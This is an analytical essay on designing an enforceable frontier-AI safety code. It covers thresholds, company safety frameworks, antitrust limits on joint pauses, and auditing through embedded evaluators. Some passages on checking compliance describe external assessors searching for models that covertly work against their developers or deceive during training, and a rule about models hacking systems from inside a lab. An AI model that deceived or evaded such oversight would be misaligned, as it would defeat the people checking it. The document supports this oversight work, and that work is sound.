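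Thresholds that move can be worse. In July 2023 the White House commitments covered models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that stayed just behind the leader had no obligations. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A leading developer could then release a model slightly weaker than its best without testing it, while a company far behind had to test models that its rivals had surpassed long ago.

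A threshold can also describe what a model can do, which is what matters but is difficult to define precisely. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally became nine times better by some measure in a year, they would have to become 81 times better. Anthropic has repeatedly revised this threshold and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A code would do better to use computing power to decide which models a company must test, and capability to decide what safeguards those models need. An outside body could lower the computing threshold every six months as efficiency improves.

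Any code for AI will need frequent revision, and it is often hard to tell whether a revision improves the code or weakens it. One of Anthropic's triggers for a full assessment was three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended this to six months, saying that frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards, it reduced the range of insiders that the security measures in that set had to stop. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which could happen without an employee stealing the model. Both reasons are plausible, but both changes also made the policy easier to follow.

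A code can make it harder to loosen a rule than to tighten one. With six members, tightening a rule might take four votes, while loosening it would take five votes and a published opinion from outside experts. The looser rule would apply only to models whose training started after the vote, so no company could loosen the rule for a model it had already built. Before replacing a test, the members would run the old and new versions on the same set of past models and check that the new one catches everything the old one did. The replacement for an obsolete test would fail that check, so adopting it would require the same five votes and outside opinion as loosening a rule.

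### The European Union's code

The most detailed shared text so far is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only this chapter. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Code as detailed guidance on how to comply with the EU's AI Act, and says it requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself covers relatively little.

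The chapter contains ten commitments. A developer starts by writing a safety framework. For each model, it identifies the serious risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It analyses these risks using tests and other evidence, and compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. Other commitments cover safeguards, protection against theft, responsibilities within the company, and a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers.

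Some of the Code's deadlines are as exact as those in the rewritten clause. A developer has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. It must reassess its framework at least once a year. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

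The Code is weaker on limits to risk. Each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides what is acceptable, so two signatories can follow the same steps and accept very different levels of risk. The AI Office can question their choices, a power no one has under the Accord. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that developers' wide discretion and the industry's role in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

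### What companies promise by themselves

Each developer's safety framework has the same gap, and the developer can also rewrite it without anyone else's agreement. In an early comparison of three developers' frameworks, METR found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Since then, all four developers compared here (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or removed such promises.

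Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were well short of the danger thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. The July 2026 version commits the company to delay in only two situations, and only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

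Neither covers the situation that worries people most, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". If it goes ahead mainly because rivals are adding to the danger anyway, the risk report must compare its safeguards with those of its competitors. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. These duties can be checked, but they only require the company to get approval and explain itself, so it can meet them without pausing or limiting its AI development.

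Besides the danger of pausing alone, Anthropic said it made the change because its tests had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards by itself. RAND, a research institute, described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also gave a fair defence of dropping a promise it expected to break. It said it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

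The other three companies' frameworks have also had clauses about rivals. OpenAI's version of April 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's version of February 2025 presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would achieve little unless everyone adopted them. Meta's framework of the same month was less explicit about rivals. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the risk, but a model no longer meets that description once a rival's product can enable the same catastrophe.

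OpenAI's clause is the best of these for a code to borrow from, because a company has to announce that it is using the clause. But several frameworks have similar clauses, so one careless release could allow every other developer to lower its safeguards a little. A code could limit this by letting members lower a safeguard only after an outside body confirms what the rival did, and only for a few months at a time.

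### Who should write the rules

Members know their own systems best and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, but they also have an interest in choosing rules they already meet. Meta drafted the Accord within days. The EU had independent experts write its code, which took about ten months and several drafts, with comments from developers, academics and campaigners. The experts set deadlines for reporting incidents and listed risks that companies must assess, but they let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

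Standards bodies are used to writing exact, testable rules, and auditors know how to work with them, but the bodies are slow. Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the standards meant to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. A test of a frontier model would be out of date long before a process like that finished.

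There is also a serious argument against writing exact rules. Anthropic used to list the controls that each future level of capability would require, but found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to have developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, in whatever way they choose. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. An enforceable code can leave the content of the argument open and still specify who judges it, what evidence they see, and that the developer can't release the model until they accept it.

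A small group of outside experts should probably write the tests and set the pass mark for the hacking rule, since members have most to gain from leniency there. Members would comment on drafts, correct technical mistakes, and then vote on the whole package, so that no company could strike out the one rule it expected to fail. A standards body could take over the parts that change slowly, such as log formats and auditors' qualifications.

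## Keeping the agreement within competition law

When the members of a safety code vote to adopt a shared test or release rule, they are making an agreement between competitors. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts such agreements because companies that stop competing can charge more and improve their products less. Drafters need to know its limits because some of the most useful terms of a safety code resemble those of a cartel.

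### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts use two tests. Under the first, they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning that companies can't defend them by pointing to good motives or good results. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, share out customers or limit output.

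Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, which usually includes showing that the companies have enough of the market to do real damage. The companies can answer that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

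Losing under either test is expensive because private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose a six-month joint delay makes a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million customers. Together they lose $60 million, so the damages are $180 million, and they can demand the whole sum from any one of the companies.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that decides on its own to hold back a model doesn't break it, even if rivals later do the same. But a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A court could call that a limit on output and condemn it per se. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on college football broadcasts, which says that courts ordinarily treat output limits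 this way. The Court struck down the limits in that case, but it used the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers would struggle to claim the same treatment, since each can sell a model without any agreement with the others.

### Five cases that matter for a code

In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and rejected it without deciding whether low bids made buildings less safe. A coalition therefore can't expect to win by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous. It would do better to argue that a shared test benefits competition by helping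 customers compare products. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But he doubts that a developer's lawyers would want to spend years in court testing that argument.

Two cases concern companies that misused safety standards against a rival. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit (the pipe that protects electrical wiring) wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, and won by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic-conduit maker $3.8 million in damages before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The defence had argued that the vote was a form of lobbying, since governments routinely turned the code into law, but the Court rejected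 this. The Accord's signatories, who expect that some of their measures may become law, could not rely on that defence either.

In *Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading maker of boiler safety devices sat on the committee that interpreted an engineering society's boiler code. He helped write an inquiry to the committee, and its chairman replied with a letter implying that a feature of a small competitor's device was dangerous. The leading company's salespeople then showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme. A coalition could likewise be liable if a member's employee used its testing committee to discredit a holdout's model. This is another reason to have outside experts set the pass mark.

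The other two cases deal with exclusion. Radiant Burners made gas heaters, and an association of gas companies and appliance makers twice refused them its seal of approval. The company alleged that the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors, and that utilities refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this conduct, if proven, would be a per se violation.

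In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled one member without a hearing. The Court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal per se, because nobody had shown that the cooperative dominated the market or controlled something the shop needed to compete. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

Expelling a developer from a code therefore carries fairly little legal risk if the developer can still train and sell models, but the risk becomes serious if the members also cut off something it can't do without. Nvidia, whose chips most developers depend on, is a member of the Accord, so an agreement to deny chips to holdouts would resemble the utilities' refusal to supply gas.

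### Which terms carry the most risk

The ratings below are judgements based on these cases and Felstead's analysis, and the details of a real agreement could change any of them.

| Term | Legal risk | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat reports | Low | Details of customers, costs or launch plans | Technical details only, sent through a neutral body |
| Common tests | Low | A test built around one member's product | Outside experts, published methods, access for non-members |
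| Common minimum safeguards | Low to moderate | Costs that only the largest developers can bear, or a ban on doing better | A required result that each company can reach in its own way |
| Joint delay of release | High | A fixed delay for every model, or dates that members set together | A delay only for a model that failed a test, with an auditor deciding |
| Joint limit on training | Very high | An open-ended cap on computing power | A law that imposes the limit |
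| Boycott of holdouts | Very high | Control over chips or computing power | Each company deciding alone whom to deal with |

The most important factor is how much freedom to compete the members give up. Developers that agree to run the same test can still race to pass it first, but agreeing on a release date stops them from racing to release. The members' share of the market matters too, and a coalition of frontier developers would have most of it. This conflicts with the aim of bringing in every developer, because if they all join a code with anticompetitive terms, customers have no other supplier.

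Information about a rival's plans can also help companies coordinate prices or launches. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warned that an alliance of AI companies sharing sensitive information and best practices risked breaching Section 1, even if its intentions were good. Developers already seem cautious about what they share. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they included only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit.

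Felstead also compares versions of coordinated pausing, in which one model's failed test leads several developers to stop related work. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, but much greater if they sign a formal agreement to pause. A middle version, in which each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

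Conditional promises have a similar problem, because a plaintiff can describe one company's public promise as an offer and a rival's matching promise as acceptance. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safety-conscious competitor comes closer to an agreement. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance.

The rewritten hacking rule from the previous section is reasonably safe by these standards, because it holds back only a model that an auditor has failed. However, it also requires a company whose model fails to tell the other members within three days, which reveals that its launch may be delayed. The company should instead notify the auditor, who can pass on a technical warning without naming the company or the product.

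### Precautions, in order

1. **Have lawyers present.** An antitrust lawyer approves the agenda before each meeting, attends all of it and stops any discussion that strays. Someone keeps accurate minutes.
2. **Write down the purpose.** The members record which danger each term addresses and why a milder term would not be enough. This won't save a term that is illegal per se, but it helps under the rule of reason. It helps only if private messages agree with it. An email saying that a delay "gives us time to catch up" would do a lot of damage.
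3. **Keep membership open.** Any developer that meets published criteria can join, and non-members can use the tests. Fees rise with a company's size so that small developers can afford them.
4. **Give companies a right of appeal.** Before the coalition rejects or expels a company, it gives reasons and time to respond. People with no stake in a competitor hear the appeal. *Northwest* doesn't make this a legal requirement in every case, but a fair hearing makes it harder to claim that rivals forced a company out for commercial reasons.
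5. **Don't discuss prices or launch dates.** The same goes for costs, customers and unreleased features. If an auditor needs a launch date to schedule a test, the company tells only the auditor.
6. **Ask an agency for its opinion.** The Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. Neither stops customers or states from suing.

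Agency opinions can take months, which Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) considers too slow for urgent work. But during the Covid-19 pandemic, the two agencies aimed to answer requests about health projects within seven days. A coalition could also begin with the low-risk terms while it waits for an answer about joint delays.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives some protection. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. To get the lower damages, companies normally notify the government of a written agreement. Just Security objects that this process doesn't suit researchers who need to contact another company quickly. The act would suit a coalition with a written plan to develop tests, but not one that wants to pause, because it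 excludes agreements to restrict output.

### The request for a waiver and the lawsuit that followed

In a September 2026 essay on slowing frontier development, Dario Amodei wrote that government mediation would be useful and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because much joint safety work needs no waiver, although a joint slowdown probably does.

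According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. The proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs argue that this made their subscriptions less valuable, and they want treble damages, a court order to stop and a jury trial.

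The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. It contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and it doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. It uses Amodei's waiver request against the companies, arguing that he would not have asked unless they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. This inference seems weak, because a careful company might request a waiver for a plan that turned out to be legal.

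The plaintiffs will also have trouble proving that an agreement existed. A chief executive can praise a rival's idea and then adopt it independently, and courts dismiss complaints that show only similar behaviour. The plaintiffs have stronger evidence in the weeks of contact that Lehane confirmed, but the companies could have discussed safety methods without agreeing on a pace. If the plaintiffs do prove an agreement, they will still have to show how much better the models would have been without it.

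Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. US law generally protects such requests. It doesn't protect an agreement just because officials encouraged it, so the White House's role in the Accord gives its members no immunity. The known coverage of *Buist* dates from the week the lawsuit was filed, and the plaintiffs' claims are still allegations.

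### The Banks and Schiff bill

Congress already had a proposal for an exemption before Amodei asked for one. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. Banks's press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. One target is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers collected from a competitor's. But the bill's list of risks also includes help with making weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, AI that people can no longer control, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

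The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance about these risks if they acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses. This part does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI if the exclusive purpose was to reduce the listed risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

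A purpose can count as "exclusive" here even if an insubstantial part of the action has another purpose. Companies would have to prove that they qualified, so someone could still sue them and argue about their motives. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a plan if the companies failed to prove that they qualified, or if the department showed that the plan was likely to increase overall risk.

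This would cover most of what a safety code needs, including a joint delay, but it has some weaknesses. The companies would have to give notice but would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices from the public, so customers might not know that a delay was a joint decision. The bill explicitly bans boycotts only in the part on sharing information, so a group that agreed to limit the "use" of a holdout's model might try to claim protection under the other part. Congress could fix these problems by requiring a public summary, setting an expiry date and applying the ban on boycotts to both parts.

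PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, lists the bill as referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee and records no further activity. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that, in a separate effort earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Congress had not enacted an exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued.

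### Whether developers need an exemption

Supporters of the bill say that legal uncertainty already prevents useful work. An article in Just Security cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article was written by people with a stake in the debate, who developed an earlier version of the proposal and whose organisation advised the bill's sponsors. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation.

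They expect official guidance to help, but not enough. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption for such sharing 20 months later. Companies can learn from guidance what federal agencies think, but the guidance doesn't bind a customer who sues.

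Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance or quick answers from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition, but still preferred guidance because it is easier to change than a law. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the contributors beside their answers, which makes their expertise harder to judge.

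Others distrust the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", although it proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The suspicion is reasonable because an agreed slowdown would suit a company that is already ahead, though a company can consistently want both.

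Felstead falls between these camps. He opposes a general exemption but would let Congress protect narrow, temporary limits on output tied to a specific danger. He also wants the agencies to replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Restoring the old guidelines would do little for a frontier coalition, because their general safe zone covered only groups with up to 20% of a market. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach certain capabilities, because they would then be obeying the law rather than agreeing with each other.

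The opponents are right about most of a code, since good guidance should be enough for threat reports, tests and reasonable safeguards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also argues that existing routes leave more room for joint work than the debate suggests. Guidance is not enough for a joint delay or a limit on training, because a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented a suit like *Buist*. Until Congress acts, a code should leave out those two terms and rely on rules that hold back a model only when that model fails its own tests.

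### Agreements that also affect Europe

An American exemption would not protect a coalition in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition by "object" (their basic aim) or by effect. American law makes a similar distinction, but EU law lets companies defend both kinds of agreement. They must show that the agreement improves products or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that enough competition remains. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

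In 2008, the EU's highest court held that an agreement among Irish beef processors to cut capacity by about a quarter restricted competition by object, even though the industry had too much capacity. A joint limit on training could face the same objection. EU law is more permissive toward joint research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes an EU regulation which says that the most progress can be expected when partners contribute complementary skills or assets. The EU's guidelines also approve of most technical standards if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, access is fair and nobody has to comply. A binding safety code fails the last condition, so its members would have to examine its effects more closely. They should also leave every company free to exceed the minimum, since the EU has punished carmakers that agreed to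 hold back cleaner technology.

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver like the one Amodei wants. However, the European Commission can give companies informal guidance on new legal questions. A coalition whose members sell in Europe should ask the Commission about the same draft it sends to the Justice Department.

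## Checking compliance and penalising breaches

Once lawyers have cleared a code's terms, members need a way to check who is following them, and penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating. A company can report on itself, let other members inspect it, hire an outside auditor, or let evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. The value of each method depends on who pays the checker, what the checker sees, who can remove parts of the findings, and who can publish them.

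### What companies report about themselves

Self-reporting is inexpensive, and a company's own staff know its models best. But the company also chooses the wording, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

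In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public report had said "less than two", which was accurate but understated the acceleration, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because a doubling of progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

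METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had also criticised an earlier report, Anthropic's from February 2026, for not adequately supporting its conclusion. For that review, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version and to Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

After METR published its findings in November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public text. Days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outsider compare the two versions of its report. Other developers' reports may differ more from the private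 facts without outsiders knowing.

### Auditors whom the company pays

Each of the Accord's six companies is due to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Companies usually pick their own auditor, agree on the scope and pay the fee, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Desai asked who audits the AI auditors, and an experiment in India suggests an answer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat, which already required pollution audits. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent other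 engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and later paid a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment made all four changes at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It also concerned pollution readings, which are much easier for a second engineer to repeat than a judgement about whether a model is safe. But all four changes would suit a code. Members could pay into a common fund, and an independent office could assign auditors, rotate them and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests. If six companies each needed a team of ten at $400,000 per person, the bill would be $24 million a year, or $4 million per member, which is a small sum for a frontier developer.

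### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who tests only a finished model may arrive too late. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Embedded evaluators are meant to address both problems by working on the premises, with access to internal systems and staff.

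Amodei's September essay compared independent evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for METR, which would publish its own results. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no shares in the company under evaluation. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that it can't veto publication.

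This improved on the older terms, which still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have blocked that entire review, although it redacted nothing.

METR's most important result so far is its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict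 had reviewed this person's work.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR did have the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

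Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show other labs how to go faster. This concern suits Anthropic, but it is fair, and it means a code can't simply demand full publication. A code could instead have a second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, read the full version and announce whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

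Anthropic also controlled what METR could look at. It could decline individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. A code that required members to spend a tenth of their computing power on safety would need this check, and no member should be able to cancel it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, it shares a building with people from the labs, and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Gyges is right about the last point, and it makes METR unlike a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss. METR itself noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. But seven weeks after Gyges wrote in mid-September, METR publicly contradicted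 the claim of "less than two" in Anthropic's risk report, a sensitive subject on which a captured evaluator would probably have stayed silent.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Altman promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access. What OpenAI announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was narrower. It named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with its own task:

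- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as "scoped".
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
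- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers to debug and monitor training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

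Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who come in, decides on every request for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it gives an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like".

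Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The same restriction would leave a serious gap in an industry-wide code. The hacking rule drafted earlier covers all models, including those the company doesn't plan to release, because a model can break into other systems from inside the lab. Under its terms, Transluce couldn't tell the public about such a breach while the model stayed internal.

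Apollo's terms bar it from publishing anything based on talks with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Staff may still hesitate to talk, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October after a dispute that involved communications with METR.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a skipped test. A code should therefore set a maximum delay, such as 30 days.

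Each company negotiated all of these terms separately. This gives a strict evaluator little bargaining power, because the company can choose a more lenient one. A code could set the terms for every company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would be a good starting point. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for raising problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds a useful method, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove each one.

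### How the nuclear industry inspected itself

The best-known case of companies inspecting each other began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Nine months later, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down all of them.

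Every year or two, INPO sent each plant a team made up of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities. The team spent about two weeks watching operators, reading records and interviewing managers. Members paid for this through their dues. The reports were confidential, and for the first few years plant managers could ignore them without much consequence.

That changed in the mid-1980s, when INPO began using its ratings to put pressure on chief executives. It graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, at a closed meeting of the chief executives, it revealed every company's grades by name. Executives whose plants did badly had to face peers who had good reason to be angry with them. Rees considers this peer pressure one of INPO's most powerful tools. INPO's president also wrote to the chief executives of weak performers, and went to their boards if that failed.

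The hardest test was Peach Bottom, a plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly over several years, and the company did little. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The company drew up a recovery plan, but INPO told it that senior management was the problem. The chairman and the president left in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989.

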